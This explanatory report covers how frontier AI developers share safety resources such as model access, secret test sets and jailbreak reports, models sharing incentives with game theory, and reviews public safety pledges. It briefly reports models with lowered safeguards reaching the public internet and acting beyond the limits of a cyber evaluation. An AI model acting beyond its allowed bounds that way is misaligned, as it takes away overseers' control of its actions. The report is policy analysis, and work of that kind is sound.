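# Voluntary and Binding Agreements for Sharing AI Safety Resources among Developers

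## What AI developers share for safety, and what makes a promise binding

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each tests its models for dangerous abilities and keeps records of the attacks and failures it has seen. Much of this material is a safety resource, meaning something that would help another company build a safer model or help an outsider judge whether a model is safe. Developers already share some of these resources with rivals, and some with government testing institutes and outside evaluators, meaning people or bodies independent of the developer who test its models or its safety practices.

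Arrangements for sharing AI safety resources range from a sentence on a company's website to duties in national law. How well an arrangement works depends partly on what is shared, because some resources can be copied freely and others run out. It also depends on who, if anyone, can act when a party stops sharing.

### Levels of access to a model

The shallowest access is the public interface that any customer can use. Giving evaluators this access requires almost nothing extra from the developer, but it yields the weakest evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a released model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do, and that query limits can leave testers with too few runs for reliable statistics. Testers using the public interface also find dangers only after the public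 already has the model. A rival with an account can collect the model's outputs and train its own model on them, which the industry calls distillation.

A developer can go further and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or lend a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, including a harmful one. Refusals then no longer hide what the model can do. Lending a model without its usual protections is a security risk, however. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that, during cyber evaluations by two outside testers, models with lowered safeguards had reached the public internet and acted beyond the limits of the test.

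Testing before release requires an unreleased checkpoint, a snapshot of the model from some point in its development. Sharing it exposes a product that competitors have not seen, and lengthy testing delays the launch. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Testing time also varies within one company. For OpenAI's models, miclchen's compilation in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for the nonprofit evaluator METR on GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio on GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

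All of this is what evaluators call black-box access, in which the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole network to inspection and retraining, so a tester can find behaviour that questioning did not reveal. However, Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use the word probabilities from grey-box access to work out a model's size and architecture.

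Developers can also give outsiders access to source code, training data and internal test results, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows such material to evaluators but not to everyone because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

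Several evaluators can test the same model checkpoint at once, but developers have limited computing power to answer their queries and few engineers to set up and supervise their access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records that Google DeepMind allowed evaluators more queries than its customers but still capped the number. The deepest access it records at OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai was to a helpful-only or similarly unfiltered model. It lists no outside testing before release for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

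### Test sets, attack reports and evaluators' hours

A developer can give away software for running tests and keep using it. Test questions are harder to share if their value depends on secrecy. A model that saw the questions during training, or can look up the answers online, may score well without having the ability being tested. Evaluators call this contamination, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly built tasks where possible. A secret test set loses value with each additional company that holds it, because the questions become more likely to end up in somebody's training data. This makes the set a rival resource, meaning that one party's use leaves less for the others, even though the file can be copied perfectly. The holder then has to write new questions.

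The owner of a secret set of test questions can run it on another developer's model without handing it over, as long as the host does not keep the questions. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they do not log or retain evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs. Signatories of the EU Code also commit not to store or analyse test inputs without the evaluators' permission.

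Safety data includes attack reports and incident records. Developers can share copies of both without making their own less useful, but sharing exposes them to risk. A typical attack report describes a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging a request to get past a model's safeguards. If the report leaks before the flaw is fixed, attackers can use it, and it also shows that the sender's product failed. An incident record, which sets out what a model did wrong and how the company responded, can do more damage because a plaintiff or regulator may quote it.

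The main problem with sharing people is that their time is limited. An evaluator who spends a week on one company's model cannot spend that week on another's. In September 2026, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A developer can pay for an evaluator's hours, but it cannot quickly increase the number of qualified evaluators.

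Computing power is rival in the same way, and tests now use a lot of it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public leaderboard, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. Running one frontier model through a single benchmark can cost $2,829. Smaller budgets can also lower a model's measured performance. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, performance rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments that models process), and it was still rising at 100 million. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that tests with modest limits understate what models can do. Two evaluators who split a fixed budget may therefore both underestimate a model's capabilities.

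### From pledge to treaty

A developer's promise, such as "We will share serious jailbreaks," can be made at any of six levels, from a pledge by one company to a treaty between states. Who can enforce the promise depends on the level.

| Step | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | Nobody outside the company | Criticism |
| Joint pledge | Nobody; the other signers can complain | Criticism, and perhaps imitation |
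| Contract | The other party, through a court or arbitrator | Damages, an order to perform, or the end of the deal |
| Membership rule | The industry body, against its members | Warning, fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Statute | A regulator or public prosecutor, sometimes private parties | Penalties and court orders |
| Treaty | Other member states | Protest, dispute proceedings or countermeasures |

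A company that unilaterally pledges to share serious jailbreaks decides for itself which ones are serious, who hears of them and when. It could keep the promise by sending a summary to one government office six months after the repair. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that developers write their own voluntary commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them alone. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to the updated text of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). How much a pledge requires also depends on its verb. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, counts sentences with "aim", "may" and "consider" as commitments, along with those that use "will" and "must". A company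 that only aims to share serious jailbreaks can share none without breaking its pledge. A regulator might still treat a false public promise as deception of customers or investors, but the penalty would then come from consumer or securities law, not from the pledge.

When several companies sign the same commitment, journalists can compare how each one follows it, and a company that stops reporting faces pressure from the other signers. But signing doesn't give any company a right to receive reports. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document of this type. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes its contents as steps the companies said they would take voluntarily, with no regulation for now.

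To turn a promise to share serious safety flaws into a contract, developers have to define its terms. A "serious" flaw might be one that lets users bypass a model's safeguards on biological weapons in at least one attempt in ten. To "share" it might mean sending a written report within 72 hours, which the recipient may use only to repair its own models. If the report never arrives, the other party can sue or stop supplying whatever it gave in return. A third developer whose model has the same flaw can't sue under the contract, and neither can the public, unless the contract gives them that right.

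Precise contract terms can narrow a promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed in September 2026 to "employee-like access" for evaluators, and in November the company signed agreements with four of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access includes checkpoints, source code and training data, but only as each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the agreements lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. A contract also doesn't necessarily bind the developer more than the tester. Sample clauses in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish anything they learned from an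 unreleased model.

A membership rule binds every company in an industry body, including those that join later and, if the body decides by majority, those that voted against it. The body can define "serious" once for all members and tighten the definition after a bad year, without renegotiating separate contracts between each pair of members. It can also discipline a member that withholds a report. But the rule does not bind non-members. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body has no authority over AI providers that stay out, or over people who modify a model whose weights are public. A member that finds the rule too burdensome can also resign.

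A statute applies even to companies that made no promise, and it tends to change who receives the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while reporting follows a defined event and usually runs one way, from company to authority. In a statute, the invented promise would probably read, "A developer must notify the regulator of any serious jailbreak within 15 days." The regulator learns of the flaw and can penalize a developer that fails to report it. A rival whose model has the same flaw may not learn of it unless the law also requires the regulator to pass the warning on. Such laws are still scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI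 Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force.

A treaty places the obligation on governments. For example, it could require each state to make developers in its territory report serious jailbreaks. A developer that hides a serious jailbreak breaks the law if its country has passed the required legislation. Otherwise, the state is in breach of the treaty, and the developer may have broken no rule. A treaty also needs enough states to take part. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds a state only once the state ratifies it, and it needed five ratifications to enter into force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes such treaties from the declarations from international AI summits between 2023 and 2026, which have no comparable force.

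### Two meanings of "voluntary"

People call both pledges and signed agreements "voluntary". The word can mean that no law requires a company to join, or that a company can stop complying without any penalty under the arrangement itself. A pledge is voluntary in both senses, while a contract is voluntary only in the first. Membership of an industry body works much like a contract, except that a company can usually resign lawfully. A statute is voluntary in neither sense, although a company can escape it by moving its business elsewhere.

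Readers can therefore tell little about how firm a commitment is from the word "voluntary" alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's "voluntary agreements" with the American and British government testers, which means only that OpenAI chose to enter them. The Forum also calls its members' 2025 information-sharing agreement voluntary, although the agreement restricts recipients to a list of safety and security uses. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to take part when they tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

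Whether a developer can break an arrangement without consequences depends on its exit terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Under the agreements, the companies could not veto the public report, a firmer term than METR had obtained in some earlier work. But until a company approved its non-public information for publication, it could withdraw without public notice for any reason, including dislike of where the assessment was heading.

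## Why a developer shares or holds back

A developer that can leave a sharing arrangement without penalty will stay only while it benefits from doing so. Game theory is the mathematical study of how parties act when each follows its own interests and expects the others to do the same. A very small game can explain why two developers who would both gain from sharing may still hold back.

### One exchange between two developers

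Suppose developers A and B each hold a file of recent jailbreaks. Each would gain v from reading the other's file, because it could fix the same flaws in its own model. Each would lose c by handing over its own file, because the rival would learn how its safeguards work and a leak could lead to a lawsuit. Assume v > c > 0, so a swap leaves each better off by v − c. With v = 10 and c = 6, the four outcomes are as follows, with A's result first.

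| | B shares | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | −6, 10 |
| **A holds back** | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by sharing and 10 by holding back. If B holds back, A loses 6 by sharing and loses nothing by holding back. Both A and B are therefore better off holding back whatever the other does, so each gets 0 when each could have had 4. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The particular numbers don't matter, because holding back always saves c.

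The dilemma can arise even when both companies care about safety. A may benefit when B's model becomes safer, for instance because a disaster at B would bring harsh regulation on everyone. That benefit reduces c, A's net loss from handing over the file. If the benefit is large enough, c falls below zero and A should share the file without asking for anything in return. The dilemma remains when A benefits from sharing but loses more than it gains.

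### Repeated exchanges and hidden withholding

Developers release new models and find new jailbreaks, so they face the same choice again and again. Let δ (delta) be the weight that a company puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose each developer shares as long as the other always has, and stops for good after the first refusal. A company that keeps sharing earns v − c in every round, which adds up to (v − c)/(1 − δ). A company that holds back earns v once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore pays if

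(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ v, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/v.

With v = 10 and c = 6, each company must give the next round at least 0.6 times the weight of this one. If the race tightens and exposure becomes more harmful, raising c to 9, for example, the requirement rises to 0.9. Legal protection from antitrust, liability or disclosure claims might lower c to 3 and the requirement to 0.3. A tighter race can also reduce δ, because a company that expects the next model or two to decide the market has less reason to care about later rounds.

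Meeting the condition makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two developers each expect the other to refuse, both will hold back forever, however patient they are, because neither gains by sharing alone. A meeting or joint pledge can help, even if nobody can enforce it, because it gives each developer a reason to expect the other to start sharing.

Stopping for good is also a harsh response, and both sides would be tempted to abandon it and resume sharing. A shorter suspension can be enough to deter cheating. If δ = 0.8 and c = 6, a company that cheats saves 6 and loses 3.2 in today's terms from one round without sharing. Over three rounds it loses about 7.8, which is more than it saved. If c = 9, it loses only 4 even from a permanent suspension, which is too little to deter it.

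The analysis so far assumes that a developer can see when its partner refuses to share. A developer can also withhold, which means joining the arrangement but keeping back the most useful part of what it has. If the partner notices withholding with probability q in each round and then leaves for good, honest sharing is worthwhile only if δq(v − c) ≥ c(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8 and c = 6, q must be at least 0.375. Two companies that would share if they could inspect each other's files may therefore fail to share if each catches only one omission in four.

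A contract or a membership rule can add a penalty. Suppose a company that holds back pays p if caught, again with probability q. Sharing is then at least as good as holding back, even in a single round, if qp ≥ c. If c is 6 and half of all breaches are detected, the penalty must be at least 12. If only one in ten is detected, it must be at least 60. The value v doesn't appear in this condition, so the minimum penalty depends only on what sharing costs the giver and on the chance of getting caught. The table gives the requirements for the three levels of cost, with v = 10 throughout.

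| Cost of sharing, c | Lowest δ that supports sharing | Suspension needed at δ = 0.8 | Detection needed at δ = 0.8 | Penalty needed in one round if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 round | 11% | 6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3 rounds | 37.5% | 12 |
| 9 | 0.9 | None is enough | None is enough | 18 |

A penalty too small to work alone can still help. Suppose c = 9, the partner sees every refusal and leaves for good, and an industry body imposes a penalty with an expected value of 5. The lowest workable δ then falls from 0.9 to (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8.

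### Six developers and two free riders

With more than two developers, a company can often free-ride, benefiting from what the others contribute without contributing itself. Suppose each of six developers can build a safety test that costs 7 to make and release. Each test is worth 2 to every developer, including the one that built it. A developer acting alone would spend 7 to gain 2, so nobody builds a test. If all six contribute, each gains 12 and spends 7, for a net gain of 5.

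Suppose some of the developers form a group whose members contribute only if the group as a whole gains from it. Three members would each gain 6 and spend 7, so a group of three would not contribute. Four members would each gain 8 and spend 7, a net gain of 1, so a group of four would contribute. The two developers outside that group would also gain 8 each, while spending nothing.

Four is the only stable size for a working group. The four contributors may resent the two free riders, but if one contributor leaves, the other three stop contributing and the leaver's gain drops from 1 to 0. Neither free rider joins, because a fifth member would gain 3 instead of the 8 it gets by staying out. A group of five would shrink to four, because any member could raise its gain from 3 to 8 by leaving.

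Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analyzed this kind of problem for treaties between countries. No third party can enforce such treaties, so each country must find it worthwhile to join and to stay. He used two models, one in which countries decide whether to sign and one in which they interact repeatedly. In the repeated model, he allowed only punishments that the parties would not want to call off when the time came. From both models, he concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. Extending the six-developer example to 20 developers with the same costs shows why. The stable group still has four members, and the total gain is 132, a fifth of the 660 that full participation would bring. With six developers, the gain is 20 out of a possible 30.

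A minimum participation clause, under which a deal takes effect only once a set number of parties has joined, can prevent free riding. Suppose the clause requires all six developers. One that stays out no longer gains 8 or 10 from the others' tests, because the deal doesn't take effect and there are no tests. It gets 5 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't, so it joins.

The clause works only if the other five developers would let the deal lapse when one refuses. Those five would earn 3 each by going ahead without the sixth and nothing by keeping to the clause. This gives them a reason to drop the clause, and a developer that expects them to do so will refuse, hoping to gain 10 without contributing. To make the threat credible, the members need something that stops them from going ahead, such as a contract that they can't amend without the absent developer.

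Requiring every developer to take part also gives each one a veto. If one of the six would lose 13 by releasing its test, it has a net loss of 1 even when everyone participates, and its refusal leaves the others with nothing. If the agreement required only five participants, the other five could proceed and gain 3 each. Whoever sets that threshold has to guess how many companies would really lose by joining and how many are bluffing.

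An agreement also needs companies to comply after they join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. A treaty that penalises only its members' breaches gives countries a reason to stay out. He considered trade restrictions but warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A group of developers that refused to deal with outsiders would have the same problem if its own members lost valuable business.

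### Kept promises that ask for little

Many international agreements seem to do much better than these games predict. By the 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, even when there is little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague terms, limited capacity and changed circumstances. They recommended clearer rules, technical help and transparency rather than punishment.

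Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones that require little. The three compared this to a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

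The depth of an agreement can be defined as how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and value the next period's payoffs at 0.95 times the current period's. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts are more tempting to break, so they need longer punishments, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

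The same thing can happen between developers A and B. Suppose they agree to swap only jailbreaks that both have probably fixed already. Each gains 2 from the other's file and loses 0.5 by sending its own. The deal holds at any δ of 0.25 or more, and an observer would record perfect compliance. But each company nets 1.5 per round, compared with 4 under the full exchange. A developer's record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless we also know what it would have shared without the agreement.

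The history that Downs and colleagues present mostly supports their argument. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where commitments did deepen, enforcement also grew. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously object, while its predecessor had used sanctions only once.

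Deep cooperation without formal penalties is evidently possible, at least when the parties' interests are changing quickly. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and reduced strategic arsenals both made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know what would have happened otherwise. That reply is weaker for the intermediate-range treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

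Both camps value transparency as a remedy, but for different reasons. Its advocates expect a party to hesitate to cheat if others are likely to find out. Downs and colleagues answer that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction to it. They cite the naval treaty of the 1920s, which Japan violated by secretly building ships above the agreed limits. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to many that it knew about. In the sharing game, raising q achieves little if p is zero and the partner keeps sharing regardless.

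### Where the cost of sharing comes from

The games above treat c as given. Two studies of computer security examine where c comes from, in a setting similar to the exchange of jailbreaks. From the late 1990s, the US government encouraged industries to set up centres where companies could share information about attacks and defences.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. The firms don't compete for customers, and shared information never leaks. If an outside body enforces sharing, both firms' total costs fall. If the firms choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

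Sharing has no direct cost in the model, but it leads the partner to spend less, which leaves the firm that shares with less of the partner's work to draw on. In the simplest version, suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own. If both share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only 6.67 for the same level of security. If A stops sharing, B has to go back to spending 10. A still receives half of what B learns, so it now spends only 5. B has the same incentive to stop, and once both have stopped, each spends 10 again. Legal protection would not help these two firms, because neither fears a lawsuit.

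Enforced sharing can also leave a firm less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose. But the public might not be, if the breach also harms outsiders. Similarly, an AI developer that receives a rival's test suite could do less testing of its own.

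Gordon and colleagues propose a remedy in which the sharing body charges each firm for the breaches the other actually suffers and pays it a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then bear the full cost of holding back, and the payments would cancel out on average if everyone behaved well. However, the body would have to verify every loss, which is hard for a stolen customer database and would be harder still for the harm caused by a single jailbreak.

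*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two competing firms each decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks, but customers also trust a firm more when they know it receives security information from a competitor. If this gain in trust is large enough, both firms share part of what they know. They never share everything, because the model assumes that the harm from leaks eventually outweighs the benefit of sharing more.

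In this model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, its rival does too. The firms also share more when their products are closer substitutes, which seems to contradict the idea that a tighter race makes sharing harder. They do so because sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, which leads the rival to raise its price. The sharer can then charge more as well, a benefit that antitrust authorities would look at closely.

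The result also depends on shared information making the firm that receives it more attractive to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm would share anything if it made the recipient less attractive. A firm's security spending can also draw customers away from its competitor, and the stronger this effect, the less both firms share and invest. For AI developers, much may depend on how the public reacts to an accident. Each company gains from making the others safer if one company's dangerous model makes people lose trust in all of them, but not if people simply switch to a competitor. The model also leaves out any race to be first, in which a small lead could be worth more than years of higher prices.

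### Models of an AI race

Several papers model that race directly, although they study whether developers take precautions, not whether they share. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each company either always follows safety precautions or always ignores them. Those that ignore them move faster towards a large prize but risk a disaster. The paper examines when an outside body should enforce safety, and when the benefits of speed exceed the risk, so that forcing everyone to slow down would do more harm than good.

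A regulator who punishes all risk-taking will sometimes get the second case wrong. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests an alternative in which companies may pledge to act safely, and only those that break their pledge face a sanction, either from peers or from an institution. In a short race, this produced good outcomes for society in every scenario the paper examined. These commitments are binding once made, so the result supports enforceable contracts and membership rules much more than it supports a pledge on a website.

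How companies are connected can also matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, reports that less regulation is needed when a few participants have far more connections and influence than the rest. Frontier AI may be similar, with a handful of companies that everyone else watches.

How hard cooperation looks in such a game depends largely on the payoffs its designer chooses. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which two safe companies earn 1.0 each per round and two unsafe companies earn 2.0 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe company earns 0.6. Unsafe work also moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1. Unlike the sharing game, this one pays both companies more per round when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so only the growing risk of a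 private disaster gives them a reason to be careful. When frontier language models played the game, they followed more extreme policies than people did.

The most recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the risk of a shared disaster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the paper examines when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed, from a full pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

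If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is, where a leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety. At intermediate risk, both strategies are stable and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the repeated sharing game.

The model treats safety progress as coming from outside, but its results suggest that sharing safety resources could make restraint easier to sustain. Suppose two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, and the disaster risk above the threshold is constant. Pacing together is then worth at least as much as racing together if that risk is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at full speed. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and g is 0.5, the annual disaster rate must be at least 10 percent. If shared tests and attack reports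 raised g to 0.75, a rate of 5 percent would be enough. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Breaking an arrangement for restraint is more attractive to a firm when its internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Like withholding, this is a problem of detection. It gives developers a reason to show one another their capabilities before release, although this is the information they have the strongest commercial reason to keep secret.

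### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

All of these models assume that parties calculate. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested how people behave when they share a resource that, like a fishery or a groundwater basin, loses value when too many people draw on it. It compared groups that could talk, groups that could punish and groups that could do both. Elinor Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) gives the results in full.

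In each round, every subject received either 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a common pool. The pool paid well if the group invested little in it and badly if the group invested a lot. Each person could gain by investing more, at the others' expense. Subjects chose privately and at first could not communicate. With 10 tokens each, groups earned 37 percent of the maximum available. With 25 tokens each, which allowed much heavier overuse, they earned −3 percent.

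Some groups then met face to face before every round. Nobody could enforce what they agreed, and afterwards they learned only the group's total investment, not who had cheated. Other groups didn't talk, but they saw what each member had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. A third set had one discussion and could then fine each other. Finally, six experienced groups could decide for themselves whether to have fines and how large to make them, and four chose to have them.

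| Rules in the 25-token game | Share of the maximum earned | After the cost of fees and fines | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | | |
| Talk before every round | 62% | | 13% |
| Fines alone | 39% | Gain wiped out | |
| One talk, then fines | 85% | 69% | |
| Group chose its own fines | 93% | | 4% |
| Group could choose fines but did not | 56% | | 42% |

Contrary to the predictions of standard game theory, talk changed people's behavior, and some people paid to punish others. Most kept promises that they could have broken anonymously, and those who broke them often returned to the agreed level after the others complained. The temptation to overuse still mattered. In the 10-token game, where overuse paid less, talk brought groups close to the maximum, and subjects broke the agreement only 5 percent of the time.

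Fines worked badly when subjects could not talk, partly because people sometimes misused them. Ostrom describes subjects who, after being fined, took "blind revenge" on low investors, whom they suspected of fining them. Without an agreement, the group also had no shared standard for what deserved a fine. An industry body that can suspend members but has never settled which jailbreaks they must report would have a similar problem.

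The 93 percent result is the most striking, but it comes from only four groups. These groups also selected themselves, and people who can agree on fines may be more cooperative to begin with. Comparing them with the two remaining groups therefore can't separate the effect of the fines from any effect of having more cooperative members.

Later experiments have favoured talk over fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on an experiment by Ostrom and others in which subjects harvested tokens from a shared field in a computer simulation. Talk had lasting benefits, but costly fines did not improve harvests. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes another experiment in which punishment by peers raised neither cooperation nor yields, even in groups that could also talk. The laboratory evidence for adding penalties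 to an agreement is therefore weaker than the 1992 experiments alone suggest.

Experiments of this kind can show that a rule changes behaviour, because the researcher can alter the rule and keep the payoffs the same. They also show that unenforced promises sometimes matter. Mestelman (2014) notes in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* that researchers have since gone beyond university campuses and recruited people who make their living from shared resources. But these subjects also decide for themselves, while a company's decision to share passes through lawyers, executives and investors. An executive may feel bound by a promise made in person, but a successor may not.

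The task also differs, since subjects had to limit what they took from a pool, which is more like dividing evaluators' hours than handing over a secret. They all had the same number of tokens, knew the payoffs and learned the exact total after every round. Developers differ greatly in size, can't measure what a rival's file is worth until they have read it, and may never learn what it left out. But there are few developers, and they deal with one another for years under their own names, which should make promises easier to keep than among strangers at computer terminals.

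The largest difference is in the stakes. A subject who cheated gained a few cents or dollars, while a developer deciding whether to show a rival an unreleased model may believe that its lead in the industry depends on the decision. Even in the laboratory, the rate of broken agreements rose from 5 to 13 percent when each person held 25 tokens instead of 10.

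## Public pledges and how far they were kept

Since 2023, AI developers have made four unenforceable joint promises to governments, and all four touch on sharing. None sets a penalty for a company that breaks it.

| Pledge | Companies | Wording on sharing | Dates | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | "Work toward" sharing; commit to join a forum | None | Nobody named |
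| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at signing | "Work toward" sharing; "should" give sensitive details to trusted bodies | Safety framework due by February 2025 | Nobody named |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Will meet regularly on standards | Set in December, but none for sharing | An auditor each company hires, and its own board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, with six governments | Strengthen early warnings; publish non-sensitive test results | None | Nobody named |

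### What the companies signed

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the first pledge to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on dangerous capabilities, trust and safety risks, and attempts to get around safeguards. Their firmest commitment is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about threats but does not have to, so a company could attend every meeting, contribute nothing and still claim to have kept its promise. The forum's exchanges also had to be consistent with contractual obligations, so a confidentiality clause could rule them out.

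The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. They set no earlier deadline for sharing anything. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in May 2024 included developers outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. The commitments mainly concerned risk thresholds. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, companies agreed to define when a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce the risk. On sharing, the signers repeated the 2023 phrase "work toward information sharing", this time without naming a forum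 or listing topics. Under another clause, companies "should" still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments, as appropriate.

The Seoul pledges added a deadline, under which each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone could then see which companies had done so, but the deadline could not guarantee quality. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised a revised version within three months, but did not release one until August.

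The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is one page long and deals mainly with what each company does internally. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process.

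In the Accord's only clause on cooperation between the companies, they agree to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Antitrust law limits what competitors may settle at such meetings. The companies do not promise to share attack reports or incident records, and each must find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so one company's audit may not be comparable with another's.

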